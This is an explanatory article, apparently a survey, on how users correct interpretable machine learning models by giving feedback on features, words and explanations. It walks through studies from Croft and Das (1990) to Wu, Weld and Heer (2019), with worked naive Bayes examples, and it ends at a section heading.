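# How users correct interpretable machine learning models: feedback on features, reasons, explanations, rules and concepts

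## The feedback loop and what it is meant to achieve

In interactive machine learning, the people who use a model also train it, a little at a time, by reacting to what it does. A model is a program that learns from examples how to make predictions. For instance, it can find a pattern in emails that someone has already sorted and use that pattern to sort new mail. Most interactive systems let the user say only that an answer was wrong and what the right answer would have been. Since about 1990, researchers have also built systems that show the user what a prediction is based on (words, rules, named properties of an image) and let the user change it.

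### What a corrected label leaves unsaid

Suppose Alice's mail program sorts her messages into folders. Her colleague Bob writes to her about hockey, the program files the message under work, and Alice drags it to the sports folder. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, use a similar example to show how little information this correction gives the program. Alice wants Bob's mail under sports when it mentions hockey, under the project when it concerns the project, and in a folder with Bob's name otherwise. But the program receives only the message and the folder name, which fit the rule "hockey goes to sports" and the rule "Bob goes to sports" equally well. If it adopts the second rule, it will file Bob's next project update under sports. More examples would eventually resolve the ambiguity, but Bob has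 sent only a few messages and may stop writing about hockey before he has sent enough.

Alice's drag is label feedback, which gives the right answer for a case but not the reason for it. If she had been able to mark the word "hockey" as a sign of sports, she would have given feature feedback, which tells a model which inputs matter, for which answer, or how much.

The complaint about labels predates email sorters. Document search systems had long used relevance feedback, in which the searcher marks the useful documents in the first results and the system adds the words of those documents to the query. Croft and Das called such marks "very crude" in *Experiments with Query Acquisition and Use in Document Retrieval Systems* (1990), because a relevant document also contains many words unrelated to what the searcher wants. They had 20 people, 19 of them computer science or engineering students,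 write a query on a paper form, underline the important words, grade each from 1 to 3, and list and grade related terms. Searching with the graded words and the related terms raised precision, the share of relevant documents among the top ten, by 30% over a standard search based on word statistics.

Their follow-up comparison is more relevant to Alice's problem. Starting from the same enriched query, they added either every word of the documents users had marked as relevant or only the words users had picked from those documents. Precision among the newly found documents was 0.23 with every word and 0.38 with the chosen words. Only 35% of the related terms that users wrote on the form appeared in the relevant documents, so the rest could not have come from marking those documents. The sample was small, at twenty queries, and the phrases users underlined brought no gain. Still, *Discriminative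 Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) credits this study as an early proposal of feature feedback, and the distinction between marking a document and choosing a word has remained central to the field.

### The loop

Croft and Das needed two or three days to return results to their users. In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), Fails and Olsen proposed a cycle in which users "train, classify/view and correct", and built a tool for it called Crayons. The user paints a few strokes over a picture to mark, say, a hand and its background. The tool trains a classifier on the painted pixels, labels all the others, and shows the result. The user then paints again where the labels are wrong. In a later talk with the same main title, Olsen put one round at four to five seconds. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues write in *Power to the People* (2014) that this differs from ordinary model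 building because each update follows the user's input at once, concerns one aspect of the model, and changes the model only slightly. People can then steer the model by trial and error without knowing how the training works.

Crayons showed users where the classifier failed but not why. Kulesza's team proposed adding explanations in 2010 and later built them into EluciDebug, an email prototype that lets users adjust the words behind a prediction. In the resulting loop, the system shows the user the model's prediction and the reasons for it. The user accepts them or changes the prediction, the reasons or both. The system then updates the model, and the user sees what has changed and decides whether to continue.

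Kulesza and colleagues build several of their design principles around the last step. Feedback can make a model worse, so the user must be able to undo it. Small changes must be visible, since a correction rarely changes a prediction straight away. The system should also always honour what the user tells it, because people stop giving feedback when it seems to have no effect, as a study of learning thermostats had found. This is hard when the user's feedback is inconsistent. Alice may file a message in one folder today and a near-identical one elsewhere next month, or give a word a high weight and then label messages in a way that contradicts it.

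The same loop can serve different purposes. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in their overview of the field, *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, distinguish learning, debugging and editing. In learning, the model starts from scratch, the system usually chooses the questions, and the method has to allow for mistaken answers. Debugging starts from a model that misbehaves, typically one that nobody can read directly, and uses explanations both to find the fault and to collect the correction. In editing, an expert inspects a trained model and changes it, and the method generally assumes the expert is right. Alice is doing learning when she trains a new mail program, debugging when she corrects one that relies too heavily on Bob's address, and editing when she adds the names of this season's teams to its word list. The categories overlap, as Teso, Alkan and colleagues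 acknowledge, but they differ greatly in how much the method relies on the person being right.

### What the user gets to see

An interpretable model is one whose own working a person can read, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a sum of curves. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer an exact test. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable for that user if

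τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

The equation holds when running the model and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and working out the answer oneself. Under this definition, a model is interpretable to a particular person and to some degree, since the equation may hold for some inputs and fail for others. Nobody can check every possible input, because even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. People therefore need a model that works through a small number of named parts.

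Most image and language models are black boxes, neural networks with far too many numbers to read. A separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction made after the fact. LIME, a widely used method, makes random variations of a case, records the model's answer to each, fits a simple model to those answers, and reports which inputs carried weight in the simple model. Because the sampling is random, Teso and colleagues warn that the explanation may be imprecise. This is a nuisance for users who only want to inspect the model, but a more serious problem for users who want to correct it, because the fault they see may exist only in the explanation. A valid correction may also fail to reach the model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) identifies the main difficulty with such stand-in models as transferring the user's change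 to the original model when the explanation does not have the same form as the model's inputs. Interpretable models avoid this difficulty because what the user sees is what computes the answer. However, simple readable models handle raw images poorly. This is one motive for concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named properties, or concepts, from the input and then predict the answer from those concepts.

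Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example that "hockey" weighed most in a particular message. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on all inputs, as the loan rule "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age above 24" would. People find single cases easy to judge, but seeing several sensible-looking local explanations can make them too optimistic about cases they have not seen. Changing a global rule affects many predictions at once, including some the user may not have considered.

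### Ways into the model

Once the user has responded, something has to change. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, follow a single request to show how much choice remains at this point. A public official asks that the likelihood of funding for a project should rise with the population it serves. Ordinary training searches a set Θ of allowed parameter settings for the θ that makes the total loss smallest, that is, the sum of L(x, y; θ), a measure of error, over all cases (x, y) in the dataset D. The request can change D, L or Θ. The catalogue of methods compiled by Teso and colleagues divides the ground more finely. One method in it extends the model with additional classifiers, based on users' descriptions of how two classes differ. The others take five routes, and the official's request could follow any of these:

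- Changed parameters: someone raises the weight on population directly, without retraining.
- Added data: the developer adds suitable example proposals to D and trains again.
- An extra training penalty: the loss becomes L′ = L + λR, where R measures how badly the model breaks the request and λ sets how much that counts.
- A hard constraint: the system admits only models in which the likelihood rises with population.
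- A layer applied after prediction: the model stays as it was, and separate software adjusts the answers that break the request.

These methods differ in how strictly they enforce the user's request. A penalty competes with accuracy on the training data, so if its weight λ is small, the model can keep violating the request with only a small increase in training loss. Added examples have to outweigh what the model learned from the old ones. A constraint forces the model to comply. A layer added on top of the model can also enforce the request, but only in the final answers, because the underlying model still bases its predictions on the same reasons as before.

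### Three levels of alignment

Whether a model follows the user after feedback depends on which kind of alignment one checks. Prediction alignment means that the model gives the answers the user would give. Reason alignment means that the model relies on the features or rules that the user accepts as reasons. Meaning alignment applies to models with named parts, and means that each part responds to the property the user understands by its name. For example, a part named "red" should respond to the things the user would call red.

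Accuracy measures only whether a model's answers are correct, so a model can score well while relying on a confound, an input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the lungs. The markers predicted pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Another classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and carry the same tags and markers, so the score stays high until the model is used at another hospital. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a test of COVID-19 classifiers in which covering the lungs in the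 X-ray made no difference to the performance of some of them.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a car that acts correctly but reports the wrong reason. The car follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its network learns to detect both concepts from camera images, but training checks only whether the car stops and goes correctly. Since a pedestrian and a red light call for the same action, training does not teach the network to tell them apart, and the part named "red light" may come to respond to either. The car then stops correctly for a pedestrian, but the explanation on the screen gives a red light as the reason. A user who saw that there was no red light would reject this explanation, but would not find the fault by reading the rule, which any user would approve.

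Mistaking pedestrians for red lights is harmless only as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato's team then add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are in the road. A car that makes this mistake would detect no pedestrians, so it could proceed even when people are in the road.

### What feedback costs the user

Better alignment is of little use if nobody will do the work it requires. That work varies in how much time, how many separate actions, and how much domain knowledge and technical skill it demands of the user. Dragging a message to a folder is one action and takes a second, though Alice may have to repeat it for months. Marking the relevant pixels in an X-ray takes many actions and a radiologist's knowledge, but no understanding of how training works. Turning the official's wish about population into a penalty R takes technical skill that most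 officials lack. Chen and colleagues leave that translation to a developer, who then has to do the work and may misunderstand what the official wants.

Richer feedback tends to require fewer actions from users, but harder ones. Of the 20 people in the 1990 retrieval study, 11 reported some difficulty with the form, and five found it hardest to say how their added terms related to the query, whether as synonyms, parts or instances. Even so, people do not necessarily prefer to give only labels. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which a robot kept asking its human teachers about examples it had chosen. The teachers found the constant questions annoying, and some admitted they had stopped thinking. In a 2007 study, people saw paper mock-ups of an email classifier and could respond however they liked. They gave about 500 pieces of feedback, of many kinds besides labels.

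Many recent evaluations replace people with a simulated user, a program that supplies feedback from stored correct answers. These evaluations can measure how many corrections a method needs, but not how long a person would take to make them or how many the person would get wrong.

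## Telling a model which features matter

In Alice's mail program, each word is a feature, an input that the model can use. The simplest feedback she can give about "hockey" is to mark it as relevant, which means only that it helps to tell her folders apart. She can also specify which class it indicates, in this case the sports folder, or set its weight, which is how strongly it should count. More detailed feedback gives the program more information but is harder to give. Alice can see at once that "hockey" matters, but she has probably never considered whether it should count twice or five times as much as "team".

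The same kinds of feedback work on inputs other than words. *PRAXA* (2025), which classifies the ways people explore what-if questions with models, cites a car-ranking tool in which users change the weights of price, mileage and guarantee period, and the system retrains to match. Most experiments with users, however, have used text, because people understand words and simple text classifiers count them.

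### Active learning with words

In active learning, the program chooses which examples a person labels, with the aim of reaching good accuracy with fewer labels. It usually picks the document whose class it is least certain about, retrains once it has the label, and picks again. In early active learning programs, people labeled only whole documents. *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) added feedback on words. The person labels a document, then ticks the words or phrases in a list of ten that would help to separate the topic from everything else.

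Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, multiplies each word's count by a weight, adds the results, and picks a class by whether the total is above or below a threshold. The program multiplies the counts of the ticked words by ten and retrains. Training looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and larger counts make it easier to find a wide gap using those words. In an example from Raghavan and her co-authors, two words separate two documents equally well and so get weights of equal size. After the user ticks one word, its weight becomes ten times that of the other. A tick doesn't show which class the word favours, so the program learns that from the labelled documents. It keeps the unticked words because people overlook useful ones.

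Before involving people, the team measured how much perfect word feedback could achieve. An oracle, a program with access to every correct label, ranked the words by information gain, which is how much knowing whether a document contains a word reduces uncertainty about the document's topic. The team scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of relevant documents that the classifier finds. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

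The oracle helped most when labels were scarce. With seven labelled documents, keeping only the oracle's best words raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.72 for distinguishing car posts from motorcycle posts, and from 0.07 to 0.22 on average across 20 newsgroup topics. *InterActive Feature Selection*, an earlier account of the work by Raghavan, Madani and Jones, reports that 22 labelled documents and 33 well-chosen features gave an F1 of 0.71 for the motorcycles newsgroup, while 1,000 labelled documents and all the features gave 0.52. The scores with selected features are upper limits, because the researchers also chose the number of features that gave the best score.

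With so few documents, there is little evidence that one word matters more than another, so a classifier spreads its weights over thousands of words. More labels reduce the problem. On the newsgroups, the best list averaged 48 features after seven labeled documents and 487 after 22.

The team then tested how close people could come to the oracle. Eight people, six graduate students and two employees of an IT company, judged words for five topics before seeing any documents. They saw the oracle's top 20 words one at a time, mixed with low-ranked words. Of the words participants marked as relevant, 58% were in the oracle's top 20, and participants found 65% of that top 20. The corresponding figures for a classifier that had already learned from 50 labelled documents were 35% and 38%. Participants took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document, but they found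 words slightly harder, rating them 3.8 for ease against 4.2 for documents, on a scale where 5 was very easy.

Some mistakes came from seeing words out of context. One participant did not mark "ct", a strong sign of a story about company earnings, and realised that it stood for cents only when she read the documents. Another had no background in finance and often confused stories about earnings with those about acquisitions. She still found 14 of the 20 useful words and wrongly marked five others. She only had to judge whether a word such as "shares" would help separate the stories, not which topic it indicated. Someone who labels documents poorly can therefore still give useful feedback on which words are relevant.

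Raghavan and colleagues replayed the stored judgements in simulated training runs. After seven labelled documents, F1 for stories about Hurricane Mitch was 0.04 without word feedback and 0.60 with it. For baseball against hockey, it was 0.49 without and 0.60 with. Questions about words added little after the tenth round. Replaying the judgements let the researchers repeat each run many times, but none of the eight people gave feedback while a model was training.

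### DUALIST

Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, built DUALIST, a tool that let people label both documents and words interactively. The left side of the screen shows documents, with a button for each class. The right side has a column of suggested words for each class and a box for typing in others. The user clicks on whatever they recognise and presses a submit button. The program then retrains and shows new documents and words. The program was fast enough to retrain after every click, but users found this frustrating because words they wanted to label moved or disappeared.

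DUALIST uses naive Bayes, a classifier that counts how often each word occurs in each class and treats the words in a document as independent pieces of evidence. When the user clicks on "inning" in the baseball column, the program adds 50 imaginary occurrences of "inning" to the baseball counts. Every labelled word gets the same 50, so the user can choose a word's class but not how many occurrences to add.

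The program then uses these first counts to predict the classes of the unlabelled documents and adds their words to the counts, giving each document a tenth of the weight of one the user has labelled. It can therefore learn from words the user never mentioned, if they tend to occur in the same documents as "inning". Settles tested this on four science newsgroups, using ten oracle-chosen words per class and no labelled documents. Accuracy was 71% from the words alone and 93% when the program also learned from the unlabelled documents.

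Five members of his research group then tried the tool on three collections, for six minutes at a time. They also tried two versions that accepted only document labels. The full tool did better in 13 of the 15 comparisons and often reached 90% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the available labels. Labelling a suggested word took 3.2 seconds, typing a new one 5.9 and labelling a document 10.8. The two exceptions came from how people used the tool. One user typed four words and ignored all the suggestions. The other was sorting university web pages and gave 71% of his word labels to the class for course pages, so the classifier put too many pages into that class.

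All five participants were computer science researchers, who may have had a sense of which words a classifier could use. Settles and Zhu repeated the experiment in *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers* with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The 23 people who used the full tool on the science newsgroups trained clearly better classifiers than those who could only label documents, but the 32 who used it on film reviews did no better than the others.

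In the film-review group, eleven people typed in no words of their own, while eight typed in between 21 and 62. Those eight trained better classifiers than the document-only groups. Across both tasks, only the number of words people volunteered and how evenly they spread them over the classes were noticeably linked to accuracy. Answering more of the program's own questions made little difference. This is a correlation, and people who think of many good words may also be better teachers in other ways. Still, it suggests that a tool should let users volunteer knowledge the program has not asked for, such as that "oscar" is a good sign in a film review.

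### EluciDebug

DUALIST collects words but does not explain its predictions with them. EluciDebug, the email prototype by Kulesza and colleagues, does both. It grew out of a program that Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues describe in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naïve Bayes Text Classification*, in which users could ask why a message would go to a certain folder and then edit the answer. Suppose Alice is using EluciDebug to sort messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder:

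1. The message list shows the predicted folder for each message and how confident the program is.
2. Alice opens a message. The program highlights the words it has used, and a panel headed "Why" shows them as a word cloud. The colour of a word shows which folder it favours and its size shows how strongly. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the number of messages in the two folders, because naive Bayes favours the fuller one. The panel then shows how the words and the folder sizes combine to give the confidence.
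3. Another panel lists every word in the model, with one bar for each folder. Alice can drag a bar up or down, remove a word or add one. As she types a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it, so she can see whether it is worth adding.
4. The program recalculates at once. Arrows mark each confidence that has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks the messages whose predicted folder has changed. An undo button lets her reverse any number of changes to the words.

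Alice can also file a message herself, which gives the program an ordinary label.

EluciDebug's design follows two main principles, explainability and correctability. An explainable system should give reasons that are sound, meaning everything in them is true of the model, and complete, meaning they include everything the model uses. Describing a neural network as if it were a decision tree is unsound, and listing the top ten of a model's 10,000 features is incomplete. Explanations should also not overwhelm people, as a full list of 10,000 features would. EluciDebug therefore uses a very small model. It starts with the ten words that have the highest information gain, and the designers set a limit of 50 so that users could see every word. In their tests on stored data, increasing the number of words from ten to 50 did not improve F1.

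Correctability requires a system to respect users' feedback, make small changes visible and offer undo. Explanations must also be actionable, so that users can make corrections in the explanation itself. For example, Alice can change how much a word counts by adjusting the bar that shows its weight.

### How the slider changes the model

Naive Bayes scores a folder c by starting from the share of labelled messages that are in c and multiplying by Pr(w|c), the probability of the word w in that folder, for each occurrence of a word in the message. The folder with the highest score wins. The program estimates the word probabilities as

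Pr(w|c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F).

Here F is the number of times w occurs in the labelled messages in folder c, and p is a number of imaginary occurrences. The sums run over all the words in the model. Normally p is 1 for every word, so a word missing from a folder does not make the whole product zero. When Alice drags a bar up, she raises p for that word in that folder. A click in DUALIST also raises p, but always to 51.

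For example, a model might have ten words and 100 word occurrences in each folder, with "ice" occurring twice in both. The probability of "ice" is then (1 + 2) / (10 + 100), about 0.027, in each folder, so the ratio between the folders is 1 and the word doesn't affect the prediction. If Alice raises p for "ice" to 9 in the hockey folder, its hockey probability becomes (9 + 2) / (18 + 100), about 0.093, and the ratio rises to about 3.4. If the folders are equally full and "ice" is the only listed word in a message, the program's confidence in hockey rises from 50% to 77%. The larger denominator also lowers the hockey probability of each of the other nine words by about 7%.

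Suppose Alice then files more messages until she has ten times as much labelled mail, with the words in the same proportions. "Ice" has now occurred 20 times in each folder. If p stays at 9, the two probabilities are 29/1,018 and 21/1,010, and their ratio falls to about 1.4. Filing more mail has weakened the effect of her feedback, even though she has not changed her mind about the word. EluciDebug avoids this by rescaling p along with F. The p for "ice" in the hockey folder becomes 90 and every p that was 1 becomes 10, so the probabilities are 110/1,180 and 30/1,100, and their ratio is 3.4 again.

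Whether the boost should fade depends on what Alice meant by it. If she was guessing which words would be typical of hockey messages, her guess should matter less as real messages come in, which is what happens with a fixed p. If she was stating how she wants her mail sorted, more mail is no reason to ignore her. EluciDebug treats feedback in the second way, in line with its principle of always honouring it. The boost then multiplies the estimate from the labelled messages by a constant. New labels can still shift the estimate, but they no longer weaken the boost, so a mistaken boost lasts until Alice notices it.

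### The 2015 study

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people, none of whom had programming experience beyond an introductory course. Forty used the full prototype. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, in which they could only label messages. The program began with five labelled messages about hockey, five about baseball, and 1,185 unlabelled messages. Participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. They then took a written test that asked them to explain why a similar classifier would sort certain short messages as it did.

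| Average per participant | Full prototype | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| F1 gain per action, in percentage points | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Final F1, model as used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, retrained on all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full prototype reached a higher F1 than those without it, with about a quarter as many labels. They spent much of their effort on words instead, on average adding 34.5, removing 8.2 and adjusting weights 18.3 times. Most of the words they removed were among the ten the program started with, of which users kept fewer than three.

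The F1 of 0.94 reverses the result. While people were working, the labels-only model could use just ten words, which the program chose afresh after each label to keep EluciDebug's explanations readable, whereas users of the full prototype ended up with about 36 words of their own. The researchers later retrained all the classifiers on every word in the messages each participant had labelled, leaving out people's adjustments to words. The labels-only group, with 182 labels against 47, then scored higher. The ten-word limit had lowered that group's earlier score, which fits the finding by Raghavan's team that a classifier needs a short word list while labels are few and benefits from a longer one as they accumulate.

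The advantage of word feedback is thus per action. When the researchers compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group never did better, with either set of words. But that group labelled a message about sport roughly every ten seconds, and had plenty left to label. When labelling is this quick and messages are plentiful, it may be better simply to collect labels and let the model use every word. Alice cannot do this with Bob's mail, because he has sent too little. It remains unclear from the study how well a model would do with both all the words and the user's adjustments.

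Users of the full prototype also understood the classifier better, scoring 52% higher on a test than the other group. Most of the difference came from questions about words that appeared in the training messages but had no obvious link to a topic. On these, users of the full prototype scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. Neither group learned much about folder size, the other half of the classifier's calculation. Users of the full prototype saw a bar chart of it in every explanation but scored only 1.8 out of 8 on those questions, and most people in both groups got none of them right. People who understood the classifier better tended to end up with better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). One group had both the explanations and the word controls and the other had neither, so the study cannot separate their effects.

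The researchers found no evidence in a workload questionnaire that the full prototype was more demanding, and its users rated it as more helpful, at 4.8 against 4.3 out of 6. In the object-detection experiments reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, however, people who gave more interactive feedback had a lower opinion of the system afterwards.

### The words people choose

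An oracle always picks the words that best predict the labels in a particular dataset. In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) examined what happens when ordinary users pick the words. They recruited 43 people, none of whom were computer science students or had a background in machine learning, and showed them 24 labelled newsgroup posts about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Participants had 12 minutes to highlight whatever they thought would help a program recognise each topic. They could choose any text, including phrases, punctuation and combinations of separate words. Each participant highlighted about 32 items.

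The researchers gave the users' words to several learning methods and compared the results with those from the same number of oracle words. When the methods could use everything people had highlighted, every method that learned only from labelled posts did better than it had without word feedback. But the gains were smaller than with the oracle's words, in some cases by about ten points of F1. Adding imaginary word occurrences to naive Bayes, as DUALIST does, gave the best results overall among these methods.

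Das's team also designed their own method, which fits a new small model for every post it classifies and gives more weight to the training posts that resemble that post. The users' words change how this resemblance is measured. If a new post contains words that the user has tied to medicine, the training posts about medicine count as closer to it and the others as further away. This method also worked well with words from real users.

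Methods that also learned from unlabelled posts were less predictable. One of them, generalised expectation, trains a classifier to meet targets such as "90% of the posts containing this word belong to this class". With ten oracle words per class, it reached an F1 of 0.82 on these newsgroups, but with the participants' words it did worse than all the other methods in its group. A support vector machine that used the words to guess labels for the unlabelled posts scored 0.81 with the oracle's words, but with the participants' words it did worse than a plain support vector machine that ignored word feedback. An oracle's words fit the data closely because the oracle has seen all the labels. When a person's words fit less well, a method that uses them to label hundreds of other posts can spread the error. A developer who tested only with a simulated user might have chosen either method.

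On average, the participants' choices had an information gain of 0.035, less than half the oracle's 0.078. The oracle's top word for medicine was "writes", which none of the 43 people chose. They preferred words related to the topic in meaning, as Das and colleagues confirmed with a database of common-sense associations. The program's vocabulary did not include 40% of what participants highlighted, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or the word "cold" together with "flu". There would be far too many such combinations for a program to include them all in advance.

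Leaving out "writes" was a mistake by the oracle's standard. But information gain measures only how well a word predicts the labels in one collection, and "writes" has nothing to do with medicine. The oracle's choices therefore favor prediction alignment, while people tend to choose words they would accept as reasons. Part of the gap between them may therefore result from reason alignment, though some of it is plain error, and a poor choice of words can make a model worse. A test on posts from another source, where "writes" was no longer correlated with medicine, would help separate these two causes, but Das and colleagues tested on posts from the same newsgroups.

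Naive Bayes has an obvious place for a user's weight, because each word has its own count in each class. Most other models have no such number to adjust, and Kulesza's team left open whether their approach would suit those models. Ten years later, *Talking Back* (2025) proposes letting people correct a SHAP chart by dragging its bars. SHAP is a common post-hoc explanation method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The paper still describes building the corrected shares into the learning process as a challenge.

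## Why users' choices of features can make a model worse

Feedback on words can make a model worse, as it did with one of the methods that Das and colleagues tested. This can happen when users trust their own sense of a word over the data or follow the score on the screen too closely.

The first mistake is easy to make because a word's ordinary meaning doesn't reliably indicate what it predicts. In a case study of unintuitive features, Qu, Arguello and Wang mention that the word "problems" predicts a positive product review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A user who marks the word as a sign of a negative review gives the model false information.

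Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets, and this division helps explain the second mistake. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the development set to compare versions of the model and decide which changes to keep. They don't use the test set until the end, when they estimate how well the final version will do on new cases. The development score is also a fair estimate, but only until someone starts using it to choose changes.

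Suppose Alice has 100 messages in her development set and tries removing 20 words that make no real difference to how well her mail is sorted. By chance, ten of the removals each increase the number of messages sorted correctly in that set by one, and the other ten each reduce it by one. She keeps the first ten removals and undoes the rest. If the effects are additive, her development score rises by ten percentage points, but she should expect no improvement on new mail. She has overfitted the model, meaning that she has adapted it to chance patterns in her development set.

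### Two studies of people choosing words

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) suspected in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* that fast interactive tools encourage both mistakes, because users decide about one word at a time and see only how the current version of the model responds. In their first study, 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 56 words would help a model tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The screen showed each word with ten short extracts containing it, and the model's scores with and without the word.

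The researchers had made up the scores so that they could set them against the words' meanings. For "amazing", the screen showed 52 with the word and 94 without it. For "life", it showed 96 with and 58 without. The team took the strength of each word's positive or negative meaning, its polarity, from a sentiment dictionary, and fitted this equation to the answers:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.30 + 1.06S + 3.46P − 0.62SP

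S is how strongly the scores favoured keeping the word, and P is the absolute value of the word's polarity. Both are rescaled so that they can be compared. The negative constant means people leaned towards "not relevant" by default. Polarity counted about three times as much as the score, though the score had more influence on neutral words. People also took longer when the two conflicted.

The second study used a real model and 25 researchers and students with some training in machine learning. Each participant worked on a random forest (a classifier in which many decision trees vote) trained on 400 film reviews. Its features were about 6,460 words and short phrases. Participants saw the 56 features with the highest information gain, one at a time, along with the model's F1 score on 100 development reviews with and without each feature. If they called a feature irrelevant, the program removed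 it and retrained the model before showing the next one.

On average, participants removed 28 words. F1 on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807, while F1 on a test set of 2,500 reviews fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall is too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't support the statement in Wu and colleagues' discussion that practitioners "degraded model performance". The study does show that half an hour's work or less could raise the F1 shown on screen by four points without any detectable benefit on new reviews.

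The participants had not followed the score blindly. They rated its importance at 1.96 out of 5, against 4.24 for polarity, and the score supported removing only half of the words they took out. But the score was so noisy that even a slight tendency to follow it could inflate the result. Removing a single word out of 6,460 moved the development F1 by four to five points on average, far more than one word is likely to matter. Some participants ended up with a better model on the test set, but the researchers found nothing that distinguished them from the others, and even their scores rose and fell along the way.

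### The simulations

Wu's team ran 97,200 simulations to find out whether the result depended on the film reviews or the random forest. In each, a simulated user went through the features and accepted or rejected changes until it had rejected 1,000 in a row. It decided by polarity alone, by the development score alone, or by the mixture of the two estimated from the practitioners. The changes either deleted a feature, replaced a word with longer phrases that contain it, or adjusted features until a badly misclassified document was classified correctly. The team combined these three ways of deciding and three kinds of change with three collections (film reviews, tweets and email spam), three sample sizes, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, and ran each combination 100 times.

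None of the three ways of deciding or the three kinds of change had a reliable net effect on test F1. The mixture did no less harm than either extreme, although the researchers had expected it to do less. The effect varied with sample size. With 500 examples, divided between training and development, the simulated users improved the model slightly on average. With 1,000 there was no clear effect, and with 5,000 they made it slightly worse. F1 typically changed by no more than about two points either way at 500 examples and one point at 5,000. The amount of data affected the final score more than anything the simulated users did to the features.

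In a pilot with only five training examples, feature selection also helped, but the classifiers still performed close to chance. Similarly, under very strong regularisation, feature selection improved a poor model, but not enough to make it good.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge limits to these findings. Their sentiment dictionary ignores context, so it treats "Oscar" as neutral even in film reviews. The participants had no stake in the model and saw no explanation of how it worked, and the program carried out every decision exactly, however doubtful. In the simulations on email spam, where average performance fell, the polarity of a word was also a poor substitute for what someone sorting spam would know about spam.

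One suggestion is to give users a broader view of the model before asking them to change it. *Orbit* (2024), a tool for designing systems that rank items, follows this advice by showing results for single examples and in aggregate.

### Why feedback helped in other experiments

These results seem to conflict with the gains that Raghavan and colleagues found with seven labelled documents and that most methods in Das's study achieved with 24. Two other experiments also support using word feedback when data is scarce.

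In *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions*, Micallef, Sundin and colleagues (2016) trained a model on 81 scientific documents, with 457 keywords as features, to predict how often researchers in artificial intelligence would cite a paper. Twenty-three machine learning researchers judged whether each keyword they were shown would go with more citations, ten keywords at a time for 20 rounds. When someone said yes, the model started from the assumption that the keyword's weight was positive and could be larger than most. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual values) fell for every participant, from 0.93 to an average of 0.84. With this feedback, the model still explained only 16% of the variation in citations, up from 7%.

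In *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2016), ten students and researchers judged the relevance of 824 words and phrases for predicting the star ratings of kitchen products. The model was trained on 100 reviews and gave each judgement a 70% chance of being right, so strong evidence in the data could override it. The judgements again improved the predictions. In a simulation with ten training cases, feedback raised the error on the training data but lowered it on the test data. A model trained on so few examples fits chance patterns in them, and outside knowledge counteracts this. The result is the opposite of what happened to Wu's practitioners, whose score improved on the data they could see but not on new reviews.

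The difference in the amount of training data cannot fully explain why the results differ from Wu's. Feedback on words helps most when labels are few, but Wu's practitioners had only 400 training reviews for 6,460 features, and a later experiment by Daee's group, described below, found gains with 500 reviews.

How the feedback entered the model probably also mattered. In Wu's second study, participants could change the model only by removing words, because a word they called relevant was already in it. The tool offered them the words that ranked highest in the training data. In the other experiments, judging a word relevant gave it extra weight, which gave the model information it might not have learned from the data. Removing a word also took it out completely, whereas Daee's model could discount a mistaken judgement.

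Finally, Wu's practitioners saw a development score before every decision. The people in Raghavan's, Das's and Daee's experiments saw no score, so they could not adjust their judgements to improve it. Wu and colleagues object that Raghavan's team did not use separate development and test sets, but this matters less when people judge the words before any model exists. Of these differences, Wu's team varied only the amount of data separately, so it is unclear how much each of the others contributed.

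### Separating what users knew from what they saw

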